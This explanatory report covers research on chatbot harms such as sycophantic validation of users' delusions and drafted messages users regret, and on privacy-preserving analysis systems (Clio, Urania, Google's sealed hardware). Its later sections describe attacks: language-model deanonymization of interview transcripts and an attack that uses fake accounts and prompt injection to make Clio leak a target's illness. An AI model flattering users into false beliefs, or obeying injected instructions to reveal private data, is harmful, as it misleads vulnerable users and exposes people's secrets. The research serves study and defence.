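# Studying harmful chatbot outcomes, such as delusion and regretted messages, while protecting privacy

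## Two harmful outcomes and why they are hard to study

Current chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn how to reply from very large amounts of text. People use them to write code, draft letters and look things up, and also to talk about illnesses, quarrels and fears. Some of these personal conversations appear to leave the user worse off. To find out how and how often this happens, researchers need transcripts of individual conversations, which are among the most private documents people have.

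A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion. For example, a user who suspects that somebody is watching them describes a technical glitch, a colleague's odd remark and a social media post that appeared at a suspicious moment, and asks the chatbot whether they are crazy. The chatbot answers that they are right and treats the glitch as proof. Thirty or fifty exchanges later, the suspicion has grown into a coordinated plot involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. A chatbot can also draft a message that the user regrets sending. For example, a user who wants to write to an ex-partner sends the chatbot's draft unchanged, the ex-partner reacts badly, and the user returns to the conversation to complain that "it wasn't me".

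*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes both patterns, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The lead author worked at Anthropic. Software sorted the conversations, and a language model summarised each group of similar ones, so each case describes several people rather than one. The quotations in the summaries are illustrative, so "it wasn't me" represents what a number of users wrote in their own words.

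A regretted message is one that a chatbot drafted or coached and that the user sent, then later wished they hadn't. Applying this definition takes no clinical training, because the user's own report is enough. The watched user's case is harder to name.

### Delusion and ordinary false belief

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of delusions in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, which describes them as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Someone who drops a wrong statistic when shown the right one was mistaken, but the belief was not fixed; someone who treats each rebuttal as further proof of a plot may have a delusion. Common themes are persecution, grandeur and being loved by a particular person. Patients differ widely in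 how firmly they hold the belief, how much it affects their behaviour and how much distress it causes.

This definition is hard to apply to a transcript. The transcript contains the belief, and often the chatbot's agreement, but unless someone in the conversation offers contrary evidence, there is no test of whether the person would change their mind. Moore and his co-authors therefore marked messages that endorsed something physically, logically or socially implausible and seemed to express real belief rather than metaphor or fiction. This working criterion covers what the person believes but does little to establish whether the belief is fixed. The researchers also had no official diagnoses for the people they studied.

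Newspapers have mostly used the term "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a wider clinical condition in which delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it is the broader term and refers to a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Their choice suits the evidence, since a chat log can contain a user's implausible belief at great length without showing whether the user hears voices.

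People have long had delusions about machines. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the bed. Unlike that machine, a chatbot answers, and its answers can reinforce the delusion. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and chatbot build on each other's implausible claims.

Part of the explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of which reply is better, and people often like to hear that they are right, so training can reward agreement over truth. In the Claude conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way a user's picture of reality could be distorted, well ahead of outright invention. But Anthropic argues in its plain-language account of the same research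 that reducing sycophancy would not be enough. The users in these conversations ask for verdicts and scripts ("am I wrong?", "write this for me") and mostly accept what they get, and a script such as a ready-to-send message to an ex-partner may contain no flattery.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

To study both outcomes, Sharma and colleagues needed a definition of harm that covered both and that they could apply to a single transcript, since privacy restrictions kept them from following a user across conversations. They settled on what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. They define values as the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, as distinct from passing preferences.

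Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. The belief is then inaccurate. Or the person might know what lives there but be pressured during the conversation into adopting the view that economic need overrides environmental protection, which they would not otherwise hold. The judgment is then inauthentic. Or the person might understand the site and want to protect it, but lack time and ask the chatbot to draft a public comment, which turns out not to express their position. In this case the belief and judgment are sound, and only the action has gone wrong. The framework takes no side on the development, and the example would work equally well if the chatbot convinced the person that scrubland was valuable habitat.

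This definition of disempowerment also excludes much of what critics of chatbots worry about. A navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after buying a GPS receiver has lost a skill but is not disempowered in this sense. A child who defers to a parent is not disempowered either, unless the deference leads to false beliefs, judgments that are not the child's own, or actions that the child's own values would rule out.

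The watched user falls under the first heading and the regretted message under the third. The first heading extends well beyond delusion. Its mildest grade covers a chatbot failing to correct a wrong statistic. Its most severe grade covers both confirming delusional beliefs and supplying fabricated information, so a count of severe cases can include some that don't involve delusion.

The definition depends on a person's values, which are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured a weaker concept called disempowerment potential. This is the risk, judged from the transcript, that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on whether the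 doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. In a medical example from Anthropic, a user with generic symptoms fears they have a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the potential is "none". If it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the potential is "severe", whatever the user then does.

A conversation counts as actualized disempowerment only if the transcript shows signs that the distortion happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The researchers separately recorded four amplifying factors, conditions that go with higher rates of harm but are not harm themselves. These are treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for instance during a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

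### Why regret shows and false belief does not

For a regretted message to count as actualized harm, the user has to send it, realize it was a mistake, return to the same conversation and say so. Many people won't do all of this. Someone who complains to a friend instead, or opens a new chat the next morning, leaves a transcript that ends with a polished draft and perhaps a thank-you. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actualized harm as a probable lower bound.

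False beliefs are harder to study than regretted messages because the person affected usually sees nothing to complain about. A user who has come to believe in a plot and breaks with a friend over it is acting on their own values and their understanding of the facts, so the decision feels like their own. In conversations where users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them, such as by ending relationships or preparing public announcements, most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Anthropic also compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Claude users gave conversations. Approval was lower than usual where the transcript contained signs of actions out of line with the user's values, but it stayed high where users had adopted false beliefs. People who rate conversations are not typical users, so the ratings are weak evidence of how common either outcome is.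 They are still a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of safety, since a deepening delusion could be counted as a success.

An outside reader can sometimes spot a false belief that the user cannot. But the reader has only the user's account, and some people who believe they are being stalked really are. The most common target of distortion in the Claude study was what a third person secretly thinks or intends, and a transcript rarely contains enough information to check such a belief. Researchers would need to know more about the user's life, which privacy protections prevent.

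### What a transcript gives away

People tell chatbots things they would keep from other people. Participants in the research behind *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) gave perceived privacy and the absence of judgment as reasons. The privacy is largely imagined, because the confidentiality law that binds therapists does not apply to chatbot companies, which have broad access to what users type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies, adds that users may disclose sensitive facts with more context than they would give elsewhere. For example, a user who might give a search engine the name of a drug may also tell a chatbot the dose, the reason for taking it and that they are hiding it from their spouse.

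Two teams have measured such disclosure through data donation, in which users consent to share their ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 people in the United States and four European countries, and found personal data in 35% of conversations. Health information appeared in 11.7% of turns, a turn being one user message with its reply. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health data in 21.31% of them. Its health categories range from HIV and substance use to diet and sleep, so the figure includes much that few people would mind revealing. Both projects used a language model to label the data. Karnam's team checked a sample by hand and found that the labels for personal data were right 79% of the time. Both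 samples consist of people willing to sell their chat histories to researchers, who may well have had less to hide than those who declined.

Karnam's team also found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns, slightly more often than health information. These people had not agreed to share it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) uses the term interdependent privacy for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share, and cites the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which people who took a survey on Facebook also gave away their friends' data. Both outcomes studied here involve third parties almost by definition. The regretted message has a recipient, and the persecution story has supposed persecutors, probably with names, workplaces and alleged misdeeds. A user who consents to the study of their own transcript cannot consent on behalf of the other people in it, such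 as the ex-partner.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Removing names, addresses and phone numbers is not enough to protect privacy, because details that are harmless alone can together fit only one person. Linking supposedly anonymous data back to a particular person is called re-identification, and it predates chatbots by decades. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Researchers later matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public reviews on another site.

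Those attacks relied on data in neat columns and a lot of expert labour. Language models have removed both requirements. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by identifying people directly from free text. The clearest demonstration is *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), which used interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had published 1,250 of these in December 2025, with some details blacked out. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and had a language model with web search look for the publications. The model found them for six interviews, and each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own skills. Anthropic replied that participants had consented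 to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Six out of 24 overstates the danger for the whole collection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and could verify a match for 43, or 3.4%. The true figure is uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were. To be able to check every guess, Wen and Li used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves online. They then took a sample of the interviews that attacking models had already traced to the right person and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. This shows how little masking helps once a transcript is traceable, not how likely a given transcript is to be traceable.

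Most chatbot users in distress have left fewer traces on the web than a scientist with a published thesis, so a stranger with a search engine may be unable to identify them. Someone who knows them could do so more easily. The recipient of a regretted message has a copy of it and would recognise a single sentence quoted in a research paper, even with the sender's name removed.

### What researchers can look at instead

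Every available kind of evidence shows the harm incompletely or sacrifices some privacy. Chatbot companies hold the largest collections of conversations, and they can use software to label millions of them and release only counts and group summaries. They can also add differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result. If these safeguards hold, such studies can estimate how common a pattern is while revealing little about any individual, but they can't show what happens to users after they close the chat.

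Moore and colleagues studied donated chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. Journalists had confirmed the events that some participants described. The researchers could follow a delusional spiral from day to day. But the logs also contained accounts of suicidal thoughts and sexual role-play, and the researchers will not release them in full, which limits how far others can check the work. The participants or their relatives had already recognised the harm, so people still in a spiral are largely missing from the study.

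Psychiatric case notes can include some of those people, because a clinician may record a delusion that the patient does not recognise as one. But the notes cover only patients in care, and clinicians write them for treatment, not research. In interviews and surveys, researchers can ask directly about regret that never appeared in a chat, but the answers depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. Unlike the other methods, experiments with consenting volunteers can establish cause and effect, but no ethics board would let a researcher try to induce a delusion, so the harms tested have to be mild. Simulated conversations, in which a language model plays the vulnerable user, expose no real person's secrets and can involve harms as severe as the researcher chooses. However, they cannot show whether real people would respond as the simulated user does.

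## How conversations are analysed without anyone reading them

Chatbot companies hold far more conversations than their staff could read, and users did not write them for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic published in December 2024, describes a system that gets round both problems by having language models read the conversations and showing analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations builds on this system. By August 2026, when Anthropic opened the system to some outside researchers in a pilot, the company was calling it Anthropic Insights, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) note in *CLIOPATRA*.

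### One transcript, stage by stage

Suppose a nurse, Nadia, opens Claude one evening and asks for an email to swap a shift. She then says that Owen, her partner of six years, moved out on Sunday after she discovered his gambling debts, and asks for a text to end the relationship for good. Claude writes a cool, polished paragraph, and she sends it unchanged. In the morning she returns to the same conversation. Owen has shown the text to his sister, who works on Nadia's ward. Nadia writes that it sounded nothing like her and that she wishes she had rung him instead. Her transcript would go through the stages that Tamkin and colleagues documented.

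Sampling can cut off part of a conversation before any model reads it. Anthropic drew some samples by picking whole conversations at random, and others by picking individual replies at random and keeping each transcript only up to the picked reply. If that reply is the draft of a breakup text, the transcript leaves out anything the user wrote the next morning, such as regret at having sent it.

Next, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) answers one or more fixed questions, called facets, about the transcript. Its instructions are to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. For the facet "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", the answer might be that the user wanted a message ending a long-term relationship. This answer omits Owen's name, as intended, along with the ward, the sister and the debts. It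 also omits the shift swap, because the summary includes only the weightier request. The regret is missing because the question covered only the request. A researcher interested in regret has to add a facet for it, such as whether the user later wished they had not sent something. Clio can run several facets over the same transcript, and the choice of facets probably matters more for the study of harm than any later stage.

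To sort the answers by meaning, another model converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so "write a breakup text" is close to Nadia's summary and "fix a broken dishwasher" is far away. Two conversations with the same one-sentence summary get the same coordinates, however different the conversations were.

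An algorithm called k-means then divides the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample, and it can be in the many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because spammers could use them to work out how many similar conversations they could run before forming a visible cluster.

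K-means assigns every point to a cluster, even if it fits none well. If the facet was the user's request, k-means groups Nadia's conversation with those of everyone who wanted a breakup message, most of whom never came back to say how it went. If the facet was regret, it may group her conversation with those of people who regretted messages to landlords and managers.

Clio then discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one user might have much the same conversation forty times. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the minimum group size, but Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, a cluster of 30 conversations about regretted breakup texts would be discarded. If Clio had sorted the conversations into fewer clusters, the same 30 might have been part of a larger cluster about regretted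 messages in general, which would be kept but would no longer mention breakups.

A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) names the clusters that remain. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, again under instructions to leave out private details. In a cluster of 400 conversations, Nadia's summary has a one in eight chance of being in the sample. The name might be "Write messages ending long-term relationships". A partner's gambling is unlikely to appear in the description even if the first summary mentioned it, because the name must fit most of the group.

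The same model then audits each name and description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could point to an individual, a 2 means it could point to a particular organisation or community, and a 3 means it might narrow the field to a few thousand people. A 5 means it contains no identifying details. Anthropic treats 3 and above as acceptable, and Nadia's cluster passes easily. The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how intimate the subject is. In one of the worked examples given to the model, a discussion of somebody's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in the text identifies the person.

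Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, since there can be thousands, too many to browse in a list. It first puts related clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a category and renames each category to fit the clusters in it. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. In an example Anthropic uses to estimate costs, 1,000 clusters fall under 100 categories, which fall under 10. Nadia's cluster might fall under "Draft difficult personal messages", which might in turn fall under "Help with relationships and everyday communication".

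An analyst can browse this hierarchy and colour the clusters by another facet. If the researcher included the regret question, the analyst might see that 36 of the 400 conversations in the breakup cluster, or 9%, involved regret. Nadia's regret the morning after appears only as one of those 36, and the analyst cannot find out what she regretted, whether Owen was hurt, or whether they made up.

### What Anthropic tested in 2024

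The system was built so that people wouldn't have to read conversations, but staff had to read some to check its accuracy. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half came from ordinary traffic and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate in 96% of cases. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. This weakness matters for studying delusional spirals, which are long by definition and may begin with an ordinary topic such as homework.

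The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. To test the whole pipeline, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second artificial set, about inappropriate and unethical topics, it got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to write such material made the test conversations worse, and they note that some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Those two categories are closer to the subject matter of delusions than most of what people ask Claude, so the 84% figure is the better guide for studying delusions. The tests measured only how well Clio recognises topics,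 so they do not show whether it can do the harder task of recognising that a user sincerely holds a false belief.

To test privacy, Anthropic ran its automated auditor on the output of successive stages for 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the first summaries. Almost all the finished cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The auditor had correctly graded 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. Models and staff had inserted fictional private details into about half of them.

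These results are good but partly circular, because the auditor that removes unsafe clusters also measures how many remain. Any kind of detail it regularly misses would be counted as absent. Planted names and addresses are also easier to recognise than the combinations of individually harmless facts that identify most people in practice.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse of its service, it switches off two of the privacy layers, the minimum group sizes and the audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. A conversation that is counted anonymously in a research paper can therefore also be identified in a safety investigation.

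### Rules of thumb and mathematical limits

Most of Clio's protections are heuristic, meaning they usually work but there is no proof that they always will. An instruction to omit names protects Nadia only if the model follows it. Several layers are safer than one, but all except the minimum group size depend on language models from the same company. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers could miss the same detail.

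The minimum group size is a firm rule that resembles k-anonymity, an older idea under which each person must be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. But the software counts accounts and cannot verify that honest people are behind them, a weakness that Annamalai and colleagues exploited in an attack on a local copy of Clio. Even without an attack, exact counts can reveal whose conversations are in a cluster. Suppose a company reported 50 conversations in Nadia's cluster one week and 49 the next. If Owen knew that she had deleted hers and that nothing else had changed, he would learn that she had been in the cluster.

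Differential privacy closes this gap by making published results slightly random. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Let D be a set of data that includes Nadia's record, D′ the same data without it, and M the procedure that turns data into a published result. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

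and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, no result may be much more likely with Nadia's record than without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and researchers commonly set it far below one in a thousand.

If δ is zero and Owen thinks it equally likely that Nadia is in the data or not, a result published at ε = 1 can raise his confidence that she is in it to at most 73%, and one at ε = 0.1 to at most 52.5%. These limits hold regardless of what else he knows or how many fake conversations he has added. Clio's layers provide no equivalent limit. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but found it difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

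The usual method for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. If each person can add at most one to the count, the noise must have a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is then √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt).

If a cluster contains exactly 50 regretted messages, the figure published at ε = 1 will fall between 47 and 53 about 95% of the time. This noise matters little to a researcher, because the number of such messages would vary by about seven from week to week through chance alone. At ε = 0.1, the 95% range runs from 20 to 80. If the company then changed its chatbot and the true count dropped from 50 to 35, the noise would hide this 30% improvement, because the difference between two such noisy counts has a standard deviation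 of 20.

The noise stays the same size however small the count is, so it distorts counts of rare harms the most. An error of 30 is negligible in a count of 50,000 requests for coding help, but it is more than half of a count of 50. If a researcher splits those 50 by language or severity into ten groups of about five, each group's count gets as much noise as the full count did. Collecting more data helps, since ten times as many conversations would give a count of about 500 with the same error of 30. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations could therefore apply strict privacy protections and still measure harms that a smaller study could not measure at all.

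Each further publication from the same data uses up more of the privacy allowance, so two tables at ε = 1 amount to ε = 2. The limit also covers only one record. If a record is a conversation and somebody has had twenty of them about the same plot, the factor for that person's data as a whole rises from e to e^20, or about 485 million, which is almost no protection. For a delusional spiral that runs over many chats, a record should therefore contain all of one person's conversations.

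### Urania, a private version of Clio

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google, tries to give Clio's kind of analysis such a guarantee. It keeps the first steps, in which a language model summarises each conversation and another turns the summary into an embedding, but replaces every later stage at which one person's words could reach the output.

Urania groups conversations using a differentially private form of k-means, which releases only the cluster centres, with noise added to their positions. It also adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the cluster's description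 from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations or their summaries, so it has no private details to leak. The privacy guarantee therefore does not depend on any model following its instructions.

Urania loses detail to protect privacy. Nadia's transcript might yield "relationships", "writing" and "communication" if those words are on the list. If "regret" is not on the list, no setting of ε will recover it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. A simplified version of Clio, which the team built for comparison, filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

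The team measured the loss on a public collection of chatbot conversations by checking how many topics in the simplified Clio's output also appeared in Urania's. Each ε total in this table is the sum of the amounts used in the separate steps, including choosing keywords.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
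| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Over the same range, from very low to high privacy, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the private clustering, which places fewer centres as ε shrinks and puts many of them far from any real conversation. They could not tell which topics disappeared, though small ones are the most likely. Even the strictest setting is loose compared with the worked example, because at ε = 5 including a given conversation can make a result almost 150 times as likely. That figure is the worst case, so the typical leak is probably much smaller. Still, the results suggest that this method is unlikely to find rare harms at ε = 1.

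Finding a theme is harder than counting one, because an unusual word in the results could reveal that a particular person used it. So when Urania draws its keywords from the private conversations themselves, it releases a word only if the word's noisy count passes a threshold. With δ at one in a million and one word per conversation, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 14 at ε = 1 and 109 at ε = 0.1. A word that occurs in 50 conversations would pass the first threshold almost every time and the second about once in 800 attempts. A researcher hoping to discover an unknown harm therefore needs many more cases than one who already suspects that people regret breakup texts and wants to count them.

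Some of Urania's other results are weaker than they look. A language model judged Urania's summaries a better fit for the conversation than the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), a Google study that describes Urania as a way of analysing users' prompts, cites this preference as evidence of quality. But when the model graded the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the missing detail more. Their test of the privacy benefit was also small. They hid one sensitive conversation among 99 others and tried to detect it from the output. Detection scored 0.53 with Urania and 0.58 with the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance, so this simple test found little leakage from either.

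Urania protects single conversations, and its designers leave the protection of whole users as an open problem. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method with the same type of guarantee, notes that earlier methods mostly handle one attribute at a time. A researcher studying regretted messages could learn roughly how many conversations concern breakups and how many contain regret, but not how many involve both, which the study would need.

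### Analysis inside sealed hardware

Differential privacy does not stop the company's own staff from opening the conversations before anything is published. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also addresses this, using trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that encrypt their memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and that can prove to an outsider which program is running inside.

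In Google's system, a phone encrypts data before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A service running in sealed hardware holds the keys and releases them only to those programs. A language model, also in sealed hardware, answers a set question about each upload, such as which topic it concerns. The software adds up the answers, applies differential privacy, and releases only the noisy totals. Google publishes the code, and a public log records which versions may run, so outsiders can check that the programs handling the data match the published ones.

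Google has used this system in Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) includes a chart of the topics that people record, produced at ε = 1 from the transcripts of users who had agreed to help improve the app. Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level". But according to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats each upload as a separate record, so it protects a whole user only if the phone's upload schedule is set up to ensure this.

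Neither publication compares the noisy totals with exact ones, so we don't know how much detail is lost. For common topics the loss should be tiny, since the worked example suggests an error of one or two recordings per topic if each recording counts towards only one. The form of the output loses more. The published example gives only totals for broad categories and doesn't describe what people in each category said. Nadia's transcript could add one to a total for "regretted a message" if somebody had thought to ask about that, but nothing else from it would appear in the output.

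The system also has to cap how much any one record can contribute, because noise can't hide an unlimited contribution. If the analyst doesn't set the caps, the software sets them at roughly the 83rd percentile, estimated from a sample of the data, so the heaviest contributors are undercounted. This hardly matters when counting topics in a recording, but if each record were a person and the system counted conversations about a plot, it would undercount the people most deeply involved.

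The proof behind "provably private" assumes that the chip's maker does not collude with Google, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware may still leak information through signals such as the time a program takes or the length of an encrypted file. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, a later design, adds cryptography to the hardware so that less depends on trusting any one party. The Recorder deployment also used a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. It can sort recordings into "reminders" and "business meetings", but it may not be able to tell whether somebody sincerely believes in a plot. Google planned to move the system to hardware that could run models of more than 20 billion parameters.

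Sealed hardware suits data that would otherwise stay on a phone. A chatbot company usually already has its users' conversations on its servers, because it needs them to produce replies. Analysing them in sealed hardware would stop researchers from seeing the text, but it would not remove the copies the company keeps for other purposes.

| | Who can see raw text | What is guaranteed | What a researcher can still learn |
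|---|---|---|---|
| Clio / Anthropic Insights | Language models, and a small number of authorised Anthropic staff | A minimum group size; the other protections are heuristic | Names, descriptions and sizes of thousands of clusters, including unexpected ones, and how facets overlap |
| Urania | Language models, and whoever has access to the company's stored conversations | Differential privacy for each conversation in the published output | Broad themes from a keyword list, with 8% to 72% of topics recovered at the settings tested |
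| Google's sealed hardware | A language model inside the hardware; no staff, if the hardware holds | Differential privacy for each upload, and outside checks on which code runs | Noisy totals for set questions; loss of detail unmeasured |

The stricter methods work fairly well for regretted messages, because researchers can set a yes-or-no question in advance and the evidence is often in a single conversation. They work badly for delusional spirals, whose themes are hard to list beforehand and whose development over time matters as much as their content. All three systems analyse conversations or uploads one by one, so a user whose suspicions grow over thirty separate chats appears in the results as thirty unrelated conversations, most of which may look harmless.

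## Attacks that test the privacy safeguards

When Anthropic tested the privacy of Clio, its system for analysing conversations, a language model searched the output for private details and found almost none. Other researchers have since run a harder test, in which they put a known secret into a set of conversations, run the analysis and try to recover the secret from the output. The attacker sees only the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters, whereas Li had complete interview transcripts to use in identifying scientists.

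A team that attacked Anthropic's real published results in 2026 did not identify anyone. In a laboratory copy of the system, an attacker recovered the medical histories of artificial patients by also adding conversations before the analysis ran.

### Planted secrets

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries (made-up email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and unusual phrases) in about 60% of them. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting a few examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had published descriptions that included at least one.

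The 96% rate is for clusters, not people. Each description quoted only a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked. If a company published results this way, almost every cluster would expose somebody, but any one user would have about a 1 in 36 chance of being exposed.

Mehta then dropped all clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to blank out anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries got through, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software's patterns included the canaries themselves. Mehta also acknowledges that such software misses descriptions that identify people without naming them, such as "a nurse whose ex-partner's sister works on her ward".

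*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of tools that remove personal details from text. Developers have usually judged these tools by how many identifiers they remove, which doesn't show whether someone could still identify the person.

The 96% figure is more relevant to researchers who want to illustrate a cluster with users' own sentences than to Clio. Clio writes its descriptions without quoting anyone, so the figure does not estimate how much Clio leaks.

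### An attacker who adds conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, first released in March 2026, Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio. Their attacker opens several accounts and writes fake conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them all in one cluster. The fakes bring the cluster up to the minimum group size even though only one real person is in it. They also contain hidden instructions (prompt injection) that steer the language models into mentioning the target's medical history in the cluster's description.

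The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a mutual friend. The attacker also knows the minimum group size, has a list of 47 possible diseases and can experiment with the same language models that the system uses. The attacker must also see the results, and if the company keeps them internal, the attacker needs help from an employee who reads them.

For ethical reasons, the team targeted invented patients instead of real ones. They had a language model write 100 chats about the invented patients and mixed these chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. They repeated the attack with four families of language models running the system.

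| Models | Target grouped with the fakes | Disease named correctly, guesses included | Answer found in the output, no guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |

A language model that guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The 39% for Claude includes guesses like these, because the attacker guessed whenever the output revealed nothing. The last column better measures what Clio leaked, because there the attacker answers only after finding a disease in the right cluster. With Claude, the attacker did this for 17 of the 100 targets and was right about all 17, whereas guessing would have got four of them right.

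Several of Clio's layers failed. The model that summarises each conversation is instructed to omit personal information, but when that model was Claude, its summaries mentioned the disease in 49% of cases and the gender in 53%. One could object that the instructions name only things like addresses and phone numbers, and that a summary of a medical question is useless without the illness. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic had claimed to protect such facts too. They also tried the attack on API keys (passwords that programs use), which are more clearly secret. They put the keys in 100 artificial requests for help building an app and recovered 56% of them. However, those requests told the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which may have helped the attack.

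The automated privacy auditor did worst, flagging none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease and giving more than half of them the top score of 5. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. That would be reasonable for a group of 50 real patients, but 49 of the 50 conversations were fake, which the auditor could not detect. Anthropic's 2024 test relied on the same kind of auditor, so that test's good results are no evidence against this kind of leak.

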